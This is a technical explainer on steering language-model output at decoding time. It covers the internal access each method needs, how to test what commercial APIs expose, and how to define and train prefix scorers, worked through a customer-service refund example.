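# Steering a language model while it generates text: methods and the internal access each one needs

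## How a language model produces text, and where it can be steered

Decoding-time control is a family of techniques for changing what a large language model (the *base model*) writes without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. As the base model generates text, a second program (the *guide*) steers the text towards a wanted property (the *attribute*). The guide may be a classifier, a small language model, or a reward model, which is a network that scores text for quality. The attribute may be anything a reader could check in the finished text, such as formality or the absence of insults.

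A guide's options depend on how much of the base model's internals it can access. People who run a model on their own machines can access every number inside it, but a customer who sends requests to a company's model through an API (a programming interface) may get back only text.

Suppose a shop uses a language model for customer-service chat and wants replies that promise nothing. A customer asks for a refund, and the reply so far reads "The refund is". The base model gives these probabilities for the next word: "guaranteed" 0.50, "possible" 0.30, "denied" 0.15 and "pending" 0.05. (A real model spreads its probability over many thousands of candidates, but four keep the arithmetic short.) The most likely word, "guaranteed", suggests a promise, but whether the reply makes one depends on the whole reply. "The refund is guaranteed only by the manufacturer" commits the shop to nothing, while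 "The refund is possible and we will pay it today" is a promise.

### One decoding step

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the task of choosing what to generate from the model's probabilities *decoding*. The model works in *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and produces them one at a time. The prompt plus the tokens generated so far are the *prefix*.

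Each step begins with the tokenizer, which splits the prefix into tokens and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. Every user has some write access at this point, because the user writes the prompt. Some providers also allow *prefill*, in which the user writes the opening of the model's answer and the model continues from there.

Next the model looks up each token number in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a token's *embedding*, a vector that represents the token before the model takes context into account. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 16,384 numbers in each vector, according to the transformer chapter of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A program that can read the table can work out which tokens have similar embeddings. A program that can supply its own vectors at this point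 can give the model vectors that match no token, which no prompt can do.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feedforward network transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*. In that model, each hidden state has 16,384 numbers, so the 126 layers give about two million numbers per token. A guide that reads these hidden states can evaluate the prefix using the model's own representation of it.

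*Activation access* means the ability to read or change a model's internal values during generation. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a few lines of code set three neurons in one layer of a small Llama model to 10. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". *Gradient access* adds the ability to differentiate through the model, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each internal value would increase the guide's score. Without gradients, a program has to find a useful direction in which to change the values some other way, for instance by comparing hidden states on contrasting texts.

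Attention also produces vectors that can be edited to steer the model. For every token, each layer computes a *key* and a *value* from the hidden state. The layer compares the current token's *query* vector with all the earlier keys, and the strength of each match determines how much the corresponding value contributes. Old keys and values don't change as the text grows, so software stores them in a cache. *Caching*, a page in the documentation of Hugging Face's Transformers library, explains that without the cache the model would have to recompute them for the whole prefix at every step. Earlier tokens influence the next one only through the cache, so editing it changes how the model takes account of the earlier text without changing the text itself.

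At the top of the stack, the output layer multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix that holds one vector per vocabulary entry, often the embedding table used a second time. The result is one raw score for each possible next token, its *logit*. The softmax function turns logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Logits of 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0 would produce the probabilities in the refund example. Their exponentials are 10, 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 20, so "guaranteed" has a probability of 10/20, or 0.50. Adding the same constant to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Some APIs report *logprobs*, the logarithms of the probabilities. The logprob for "guaranteed" is −0.69.

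A program that can write to the logits can rule out a token by setting its logit to minus infinity. If it does this to "guaranteed", the probabilities of the other three tokens double to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The usual measure of how much such an edit changes the model's distribution is the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio between each token's new and old probability, averaged over the new distribution. Every remaining token has a ratio of 2, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

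Greedy decoding then takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Temperature is a constant that divides the logits before the softmax, and a value below 1 sharpens the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. These settings ignore what the words mean. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, for example, raises the probability of "guaranteed" from 0.50 to 0.68, even though a lower temperature sounds more cautious.

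The program appends the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the cycle, and the model computes new keys and values only for that token. Hugging Face shows this cycle as a short loop in which the program receives the logits on each pass, picks the token with the largest one, appends it and passes the cache back to the model. Anyone who runs such a loop can add a steering method to it. With most commercial interfaces, the provider runs the loop and the customer sees only the final output.

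### Read access, write access and the levels of access

Permission to see a value in a model's computation is separate from permission to change it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, distinguish "inspecting" from "modifying", and viewing the logits from choosing the sampling algorithm. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues make the same distinction in their software, which uses "getters" to carry values out of the model's computation and "setters" to carry values back in. The software can do this on a remote server, so a researcher can edit hidden states without having the weights.

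If the shop can read the top few logprobs but can't change anything, its guide can detect that a promise is likely, but can only discard the reply and try again. If the interface accepts a fixed bias against "guaranteed" but returns no scores, the shop can make the word less likely but can't tell how large the bias needs to be. A program that can read all the logits and extend the prefix doesn't need permission to edit the logits. It can adjust its own copy, draw a token from that, and send back the lengthened prefix, though this takes one request per token.

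The same guide, such as a classifier, can often steer a model at more than one point. *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* (2023) applied one classifier to GPT-2 in two ways. The first, which needs gradient access, measured how far the classifier's prediction was from the desired label and used gradients to adjust the cached hidden states. The second, which doesn't, left the model's internals unchanged and used the classifier to judge the continuation formed by each of the 200 most likely next tokens.

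| Level of access | What a program can read | What it can change | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation and gradient | Hidden states and cached keys and values; with gradients, the effect of changing them | Hidden states and the cache | PPLM, which adjusts hidden states using a classifier's gradients |
| Embedding | The vectors for tokens at the input or in the output layer | Those vectors | Shifting token vectors towards the attribute |
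| Full-logit | The scores of all tokens at every step | All of those scores | FUDGE, which reweights tokens with a classifier |
| Partial-logit | A few top logprobs | Fixed biases on chosen tokens | Penalising "guaranteed" |
| Text with prefill | The generated text | The prompt and the opening of the answer | Generating in short pieces and continuing from the best one |
| Text alone | The generated text | The prompt | Best-of-N |

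*Best-of-N* generates N complete answers and keeps the one the guide scores highest, so it needs a guide that can judge finished text. Methods that intervene during generation usually need a *prefix scorer*, also called a value function, which predicts from unfinished text how well the finished text will satisfy the attribute. Another guide design uses two small language models, an *expert* that shows the wanted behaviour and an *anti-expert* that lacks it, and adds the difference between their logits to the base model's logits.

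Someone who runs a model's weights themselves has every level of access. Commercial interfaces may not follow the order of the table. For example, one may offer prefill but no logprobs, or the reverse.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Much of the literature describes access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. It defines white-box access as full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune it. Grey-box access, in its definition, is anything between the two and varies in degree.

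Authors draw the boundaries between black-, grey- and white-box access differently. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) uses grey-box for access to the output probabilities and black-box for access to final predictions only. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues count observing activations as grey-box and changing them as white-box, yet they count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not the model's internals. RUSI, a British defence think tank, was still asking for a shared vocabulary in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

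"Black-box" is the least reliable label for the access a method needs. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, proxy-tuning, as working on black-box models, but the standard form needs logits for the entire vocabulary. The paper reserves "truly black-box" for GPT-3.5, which at the time returned the top five log probabilities at each step. Both cases involve more access than text alone. A deployer who relied on the label could easily pick a method that their provider's interface doesn't support, so they need to check which numbers a method reads and which it changes.

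### Why steer at decoding time

One could instead fine-tune the model or write a better prompt. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three problems with fine-tuning: it can overwrite knowledge the model already had, it requires data and computing power, and it is impossible when the owner keeps the weights private. Some owners sell fine-tuning as a service, which weakens the last point. A guide is also easy to replace. If the shop changed its refund policy, it could swap in a new small classifier and leave the base model unchanged.

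Prompting takes almost no effort and is the sensible first thing to try. But Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens* that small changes in wording can produce large changes in behaviour. The deployer also has no setting to control how strongly an instruction applies.

Pan and colleagues compared defenses against adversarial prompts on Llama 2 7B Chat, which resisted 37.6% of the prompts unaided. A prompting method raised that to 66.6%, and a method that shifts hidden states raised it to 97.8% while refusing only 0.8% of harmless questions. SafeDecoding, which they used to represent fine-tuning, resisted 94.6% but refused 54.4% of the harmless questions. The comparison seems to favor steering strongly, but it covers only one small model and one method of each kind. SafeDecoding is also a questionable example of fine-tuning, since *A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement*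 (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) classifies it as decoding with the help of an expert model. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against fine-tuning in general than it appears.

Pan and colleagues note that steering slows generation because it requires extra computation, and that editing hidden states can damage abilities unrelated to the attribute being steered.

### From weighted decoding to the present

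The basic idea predates today's large models. *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (2021) credits weighted decoding to a 2017 paper by Ghazvininejad and colleagues, whose method, according to *A Data-Driven Guided Decoding Mechanism for Diagnostic Captioning* (2024), began as a way to generate poetry. Weighted decoding multiplies the probability of each candidate word $w$ by a classifier's estimate that the attribute $a$ is present, then rescales:

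$$p(w \mid a) \propto p(w)\,p(a \mid w)$$

In this simple form, the classifier's input is only the candidate word, not the text before it. It could learn that "guaranteed" is risky, but not that "guaranteed only by the manufacturer" is fine.

PPLM followed in 2019 and moved the intervention inside the model. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) places it among the earliest decoding-time methods and contrasts it with FUDGE, a 2021 method that returned to adjusting the logits, using a classifier that reads the whole prefix. DExperts introduced the expert and anti-expert pair the same year. Other researchers stopped adjusting one token at a time and treated generation as sampling from an energy-based model, which scores a text as a whole. According to *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024), the standard tests in this period were avoiding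 toxicity, controlling sentiment or topic, and including required words.

From 2023, the goals grew broader. Methods such as RAD and ARGS replaced the classifier with reward models, and proxy-tuning used a pair of small models to imitate the effect of fine-tuning a large one. Meanwhile, other work added steering vectors to hidden states. In 2026, Wang and colleagues sorted the field into contrastive decoding, which uses the difference between two sets of logits, guided decoding, and parallel decoding, which aims for speed. They argue that language modelling is shifting towards control at decoding time.

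Limited access to models has held that shift back. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, predicted that providers would restrict access to model parameters, and that the access they did grant would determine which ways of adapting a model remained possible. Since then, most research on model internals has continued to use small open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

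## Checking what access a deployed model gives

Access can vary between models from the same provider. OpenAI returned up to 20 top logprobs per token for GPT-4o and none for GPT-5, and for some later models, whether it returns them depends on the settings in the request. So the shop in the refund example has to test the exact model and settings it plans to use before training a guide, because a guide that needs every logit won't work with an interface that returns only five.

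### The test procedure

The first step is to record the full identifier of the model being tested, the company hosting it, the API route, the account and the reasoning setting. Reasoning models generate intermediate working before the answer, and some interfaces let the customer turn this off. A result for one combination of these details may not hold for another.

The next step is to read the documentation, including the API reference, the guide for the specific model and the changelog. An API reference covers many models, so it can list a parameter that the chosen model rejects. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* notes that parameter support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, and links to a separate guide for the exceptions. For Claude models, this step can be partly automated. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), programs have been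 able to query each model's capabilities since March 18, 2026, and in October the company added fields for tools and for ways of turning reasoning off.

Documentation only narrows down what to test. Each request below has an outcome that is unlikely to happen by chance.

| Feature | Test request | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | Ask for the top 1, then 5, then 20 | The response holds that many entries per token, and their probabilities sum to no more than 1 |
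| Token bias | Add 100 to the logit of one unlikely token and limit the output to a few tokens | The output is that token, repeated |
| Sampling settings | Send one open-ended prompt ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 1 | Answers nearly all match at 0 and differ at 1 |
| Prefill | Supply "The refund is possible but" as the opening of the model's answer | The response continues the sentence |
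| Output schema | Allow only "denied" or "pending", with a prompt that asks for "guaranteed" | The output is one of the two allowed values |
| Several samples | Ask for two answers in one request | Two answers come back |

The bias test uses a large positive number because a negative one proves little. If the shop bans "guaranteed", which had a probability of 0.50, half of all replies will lack the word even if the API ignores the ban. It would take ten replies without the word to reduce the probability of a coincidence to about one in a thousand. Adding 100 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about $e^{100}$, or $10^{43}$, so one request is enough. The test needs the token's number in that model's own vocabulary. Most tokenizers give "guaranteed" a different number when a space comes before it, so a ban on only one version still allows the other.

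The wording "nearly all" in the temperature test allows for variation in logprobs between identical requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that each token's logprob fluctuated around an average. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. To check whether a setting shifts the logprobs, a deployer should therefore compare averages over several requests.

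An error that names the parameter is easier to interpret than a success code with no effect or a general server error. Developers reported both of these harder cases in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One of them tested four models through the Responses API, OpenAI's newer route. Requests that set only the number of top logprobs succeeded but returned no logprobs until the developer added a second field to include them in the output. With both fields set, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, but requests for two or more failed with a server error on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4. The error message suggested trying again, which would not have helped. Another developer later got a request for 20 to work on GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still returned the server error.

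The same thread gives a reason to test whether sampling settings actually change the output. OpenAI's API had rejected a temperature setting on these models, then began to accept it. One developer suspected that OpenAI might be discarding the value.

A single successful call can also be misleading. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer using Gemini 1.5 Flash got logprobs for three calls and then hit a daily limit on logprob requests. Tests therefore need to be repeated at close to production volume, with the same reasoning, streaming and tool settings as the live service. Gateways need to be tested separately. Bifrost's *Google Gemini* describes software that accepts requests in OpenAI's format and converts them for Google by renaming parameters and merging messages. This kind of conversion can drop a setting that has no counterpart in the other format, so a test sent straight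 to Google would not show what a gateway customer gets.

### What the largest providers accept in late 2026

The table combines information from OpenAI's reference page, Anthropic's release notes, Google Cloud's general reference (*Generate content with the Gemini API*) and Google Cloud's guide to moving an application to newer Gemini models.

| Feature | OpenAI | Gemini 4 | Newest Claude models |
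|---|---|---|---|
| Top logprobs | Up to 20 in the reference; reasoning models reject or restrict them | 1 to 20 in the general reference, but Gemini 3.x returns none; test | Never offered |
| Token biases | −100 to 100 in the reference; support varies by model | No such field | No such field |
| Temperature and top-p | In the reference; support varies by model | Google tells developers to remove them | Values other than the default cause an error |
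| Prefill | No such field | Google tells developers to remove it | Causes an error |
| Output schema | JSON schemas, and grammars for tool inputs | JSON schemas | JSON schemas |
| Answers per request | Up to 128 | 1 | 1 |

So with Gemini 4 or a new Claude model, the shop can write the prompt, impose a schema and choose among finished answers. Best-of-N still works, but each answer needs its own request. This costs more because Google charges for the prompt once per request, even if the request produces several answers.

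OpenAI documents the widest access of the three, but it also leaves developers the most to test. Its page lists GPT-6 Astra among the models the route accepts without specifying which of the parameters that model supports. The page also describes "predicted output", which is easy to mistake for prefill. A developer submits the text they expect back, and the response arrives faster wherever the model's own tokens match it, but the model doesn't continue from that text.

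Hsiao (2026) compiled the history of logprob access for *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of language models as judges of other models' text. The table shows the state of access that Hsiao recorded in September.

| Model | Released | Logprobs returned? | Most alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
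| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
| All Claude models | – | No | – |

The forum reports don't entirely match this table. A developer successfully requested 20 alternatives on GPT-5.4, where Hsiao lists a maximum of 5. The configuration probably matters, since the requests quoted in the thread set the reasoning effort to "none", and OpenAI may also have changed its servers between the two tests. A deployer should plan for 5, because access to more could be removed.

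To work around the loss of logprobs, Hsiao asks the judging model to write down a confidence score from 0 to 100. This score can replace logprobs for a guide that grades finished text, but not for a method that has to compare candidate next tokens.

#### Gemini

Google once promoted logprobs and published a step-by-step guide to using them, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. Hsiao puts their end at Gemini 3.0 Pro in a table but at 3.1 Pro in the text of the paper. A developer's report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* may explain the discrepancy. The developer had been getting logprobs from both models through Vertex, Google's cloud service, until one day the same code produced an error saying the model did not support them.

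In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported getting no logprobs from the newer models through either of Google's APIs, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, and asked whether this was a bug. The reply was that the service was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs.

Google's documentation leaves it unclear whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs. Google Cloud's migration guide lists the settings to remove, including temperature, top-p, repetition penalties, multiple candidates and prefilled answers, but doesn't mention logprobs. The general reference still lists logprobs without excluding any model, but this is weak evidence because it doesn't exclude Gemini 3.x either, and those models don't return them. It is sensible to assume that Gemini 4 doesn't return logprobs until a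 test request shows that it does. The test should use the older route, generateContent, because a developer in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* found that Google's newer Interactions API has no fields for requesting logprobs.

Gemini 2.5 is only a temporary fallback. On September 18, Google (2026) restricted the 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. On December 1, it announced that it would start routing requests for them to other models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

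#### Claude

Claude has never returned logprobs, but customers used to be able to prefill its responses and change its sampling settings. In January 2025, Anthropic extended prefill to requests that use tools. The first restriction in its release notes came on August 5, 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting temperature and top-p in the same request. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped prefill on February 5, 2026, and Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, also rejected it. Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, was the first to return an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k value, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the same from June 30.

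On August 20 Anthropic also removed the sampling settings from the main methods of its Python library. On October 7 it warned that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in its range, if the code used prefill or sampling settings. Some older models have fewer restrictions. According to a note from November 3, 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts non-default sampling values, but the resulting text might not carry Anthropic's watermark.

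Anthropic introduced output schemas as a beta on November 14, 2025 and made them generally available on January 29, 2026. A schema can replace prefill for deployers who used it only to force a format, for example by starting the answer with an opening brace, but those who used it to continue a partly written answer have no direct replacement.

### Reasoning and embeddings: access that falls short

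Hidden reasoning limits steering even when an interface returns logprobs. OpenAI's page describes logprobs for the tokens in the visible message. The model may have generated thousands of reasoning tokens before that message, and the developer can't score or replace any of them. If the shop's model concludes in its reasoning that a customer should get a refund, banning "guaranteed" changes the wording of the reply, but the reply will probably still promise the refund.

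Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5 and its successors, but it provides a summary if the customer asks for one. Customers also can't turn reasoning off in those models or in Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that removes the reasoning before the answer, but only when effort is set to high or lower.

Hidden reasoning also restricts changes to the earlier conversation. Claude Fable 5.2 checks that everything preceding a block of its reasoning is unchanged. If a program rewrites the system prompt or an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn, it gets an error. This check would affect a guide that edits old turns, so testing such a guide requires a conversation of several turns.

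Embedding endpoints are another source of confusion, because they turn text into vectors but use a separate model to do it. Google's gemini-embedding-2, for example, places text, images, video, audio and PDFs in one shared space. An embedding endpoint typically returns a single vector for a whole passage, while steering needs the base model's own table of token vectors. A vector from gemini-embedding-2 has no defined meaning in Gemini 4's table, and the API has no field for submitting one. The vectors can still serve as input to a classifier that judges finished text.

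### Access that changes after the test

Providers can withdraw a feature without changing the model's name. The developers using Gemini 3 lost logprobs from one day to the next, and a developer in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported the same thing for Gemini 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt had logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so that loss was either temporary or limited to some customers.

The name can also come to refer to a different model. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. An application that asked for the older model would have kept running, but the shop's test results would have come from a model it no longer used. Gemini's responses include the version of the model that produced them, and logging it is an easy way to notice a switch.

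A change in the model can be harder to detect than a change in the interface. Chauvin and colleagues developed a statistical test for model changes. It requests one token of output many times, averages each candidate token's logprob, and compares the averages from two periods. They ran it hourly on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a change, so the true number is unknown. The test also used a high threshold, so it probably missed smaller changes.

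Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. For a deployer whose guide depends on logprobs, the same request can also serve as a daily check that logprobs are still returned. The method doesn't work everywhere. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, but not for those sent to its own API.

### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

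OpenRouter is a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, many of which host open-weight models. In December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues surveyed all 813 of its endpoints, each of which is one model served by one provider. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" and got a valid response from 710. When they repeated the request with logprobs turned on, 164 of the 710 (23%) returned them. Fireworks AI and Azure gave 5 logprobs per token, xAI gave 8, and the others gave 20.

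The 164 included every xAI model available at the time, several OpenAI models, and open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The survey counts endpoints equally regardless of usage and is a year old, so 23% is not a good estimate of a deployer's chances with a particular model today. The survey does show that published weights don't guarantee access. The host decides what the interface returns, so a customer who needs logprobs from an open-weight model may get them by switching hosts.

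No host in the survey returned more than 20 scores per step, while Llama 3.1 computes roughly 128,000. Hosts limit the number partly because the full set is large. At four bytes per score, it takes about half a megabyte per token, so a 300-token reply would include more than 150 megabytes of scores.

### Running the model yourself

An operator with the weights can avoid that transfer by running the guide on the server that computes the logits. vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models, supports this through *custom logits processors*, which are written in Python and loaded when the server starts. At each decoding step, a processor receives a table of logits, with one row for each reply being generated and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and returns the modified table. It can also read the tokens generated so far in each reply, which a prefix scorer needs. This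 gives the guide full-logit access but adds its running time to every step.

vLLM returns up to 20 logprobs per token by default, and the operator can raise or remove the limit. By default these logprobs describe the model's distribution before any processor has changed it. They would still show "guaranteed" at 0.50 after a processor had banned it, so the operator should judge the ban by the output or switch the server to reporting the processed values.

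Other servers give less access. *Add scores output from TGI*, a discussion of Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference server, advises anyone who needs full logits to modify the server or run the model in their own program with the Transformers library.

vLLM can also extract hidden states, by saving the vectors from layers the operator selects. This is useful for training a classifier on the base model's internal representation, or for scoring a text after the model has processed it. It is read access only. By the time a program opens the saved vectors, the later layers have already used the originals, so changing the copy has no effect on the reply.

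Live editing has to happen between one layer and the next. In PyTorch, the library underneath Transformers, an operator can attach a *hook*, a function that runs as soon as a layer finishes and can replace its output. The next layer then works from the edited vector, and the edit also reaches later tokens through the cache. NNsight's setters do the same with less code. Live editing is harder on fast servers because they often record a sequence of graphics-card operations once and replay it for every token. A Python hook doesn't run during the replay, so an edit that worked in a small trial can silently stop working when the operator turns this optimisation on.

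Two requests can test whether the hook works. The first adds a vector of zeros to the hidden state, which should leave the logits unchanged apart from small numerical noise. The second adds a large random vector, which should change the logits drastically. If they don't change, the hook isn't running.

Gradient access needs a further change of setup, because servers built for generation discard the intermediate results needed to work backwards from a guide's score to the hidden states. The operator has to run the model in PyTorch with gradient tracking on, which takes more memory and is much slower than the generation server.

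## Setting the target and training a scorer for unfinished text

"Fewer promises" is too vague a goal for the shop's guide, because a model that answered "No" to everything would meet it. Most steering methods target a distribution that favours the wanted answers and otherwise stays close to the base model's own distribution. There are two standard ways to define this target.

### Conditioning on an attribute

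Bayes' rule suits an attribute that an answer either has or lacks. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the base model writes the finished answer $y$ to a given prompt, and let $a$ be the event that the answer has the attribute. Then

$$P(y \mid a) \propto P(a \mid y)\,P(y)$$

If the shop can tell for certain whether a reply contains a promise, $P(a \mid y)$ is 0 or 1. The target is then the base model's replies without those that contain a promise, and with the rest in their original proportions. The shop could sample from it by generating replies and discarding any that contain a promise, but this is slow when few replies pass.

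Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, applied the rule one token at a time. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is enough to condition each token on $a$:

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, a) \propto P(a \mid y_{\le t})\,P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $y_{\le t}$ also includes that token. The last factor comes from the base model, and the other is the prefix scorer's forecast.

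Suppose the shop's scorer gives these forecasts after "The refund is":

| Next word | Base probability | Prefix score | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guaranteed | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.11 |
| possible | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.55 |
| denied | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.105 | 0.24 |
| pending | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.10 |

The products sum to 0.44, and dividing each by 0.44 gives the last column. "Guaranteed" keeps some probability because one in ten of its continuations contains no promise. The KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.34, about half the 0.69 that results from banning the word.

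The sum is also the score of the shorter prefix "The refund is". If the scores are right, 44% of the base model's replies that begin with those words contain no promise.

### Trading reward against drift

A graded score, such as a reward model's rating of helpfulness, calls for a different definition. Let $r(y)$ be the reward and $p$ the base model's distribution over answers. The aim is to find the distribution $q$ that maximises

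$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the base model. At a price of zero, the best $q$ would always produce the highest-scoring answer, however strange. At any positive price, the solution is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To derive it, write the KL divergence as the average of $\log(q/p)$ and move the reward inside the logarithm. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$. Only the KL term depends on $q$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $q = p^*$. This also means that any other distribution falls short of the best possible result by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use this fact to treat steering as a problem of sampling from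 $p^*$ accurately.

### The value function, and why nobody can compute it exactly

Both targets multiply the base model's probability by a weight on the finished answer, either $P(a \mid y)$ or $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Call the weight $\tau(y)$. The value of a prefix is its average weight over all the ways the base model might finish it:

$$V(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\tau(y) \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

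Adding up the target's probability over every answer that begins with a given prefix gives $p(y_{\le t})\,V(y_{\le t})$, apart from a constant. The exact rule for the next token is therefore

$$p^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\,V(y_{\le t})$$

Suppose one of the shop's replies gets a reward of 1 if it makes no promise and 0 if it makes one. At $\beta = 1$, the four words have probabilities of 0.33, 0.41, 0.19 and 0.07. At $\beta = 0.2$, they have probabilities of 0.12, 0.54, 0.24 and 0.10. These are almost the same as the probabilities under Bayes' rule, which are the limit as $\beta$ approaches 0.

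Applying the rule at even one step requires $V$, which depends on every possible continuation. With a vocabulary as large as Llama 3.1's, a prefix with twenty tokens left to generate has around $10^{102}$ continuations, so every practical scorer approximates $V$.

Some approximations also change the target. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) learn the average reward of a prefix and then exponentiate it, whereas the exact value is the average of the exponentiated rewards. They note that their token-by-token formulation is more restrictive than the whole-answer one.

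*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which controlled decoding favours an opening that doesn't lead to the best answer. Opening A leads to an answer with reward 6 or one with reward −6, with equal probability. Opening B always leads to reward 4. Controlled decoding favours B because its average reward is 4 and A's is 0, although the best answer begins with A. Rashid and colleagues conclude that a prefix's value shouldn't depend on the base model.

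Their example doesn't support so broad a conclusion. At $\beta = 1$ the exact values are about 202 for A and 55 for B, so the exact rule favours A. At $\beta = 10$ they are 1.19 and 1.49, so the rule favours B, because such weak steering leaves a real chance of ending at −6. The target itself depends on the base model, and the error at $\beta = 1$ comes from averaging too early.

### Ways to train the scorer

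| Method | Data needed | Main cost | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling every prefix | Finished texts labelled for the attribute | Labels; each one covers a whole text | Reflects how the texts' writers continue, which may differ from the base model |
| Regression on sampled continuations | Prompts, base-model answers and a judge of finished text | Generating full answers | None in the limit of unlimited data and a flexible scorer, but noisy |
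| Temporal-difference learning | Scored answers from any source, and the base model's next-token probabilities | Scoring the possible next tokens at each position | The scorer's own errors enter its training targets |
| Token-level reward model | Pairs of answers with the better one marked | Training a second language model | The data constrain only the total for an answer, not its division among tokens |

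*Labelling* copies a finished text's label to all its prefixes and trains a classifier on them. A 300-token reply with no promise yields 300 positive examples, including the prefix "The". Other replies that start with "The" do contain a promise, so that prefix appears with both labels, and the classifier learns the proportion. For a poetry task, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium, the model they were steering, and used rules to label metre, rhyme and sentence endings. If the shop instead trained on its human agents' old chats, the classifier would learn how often an agent who writes "The refund is possible" goes on to make a promise, rather than how often the model does.

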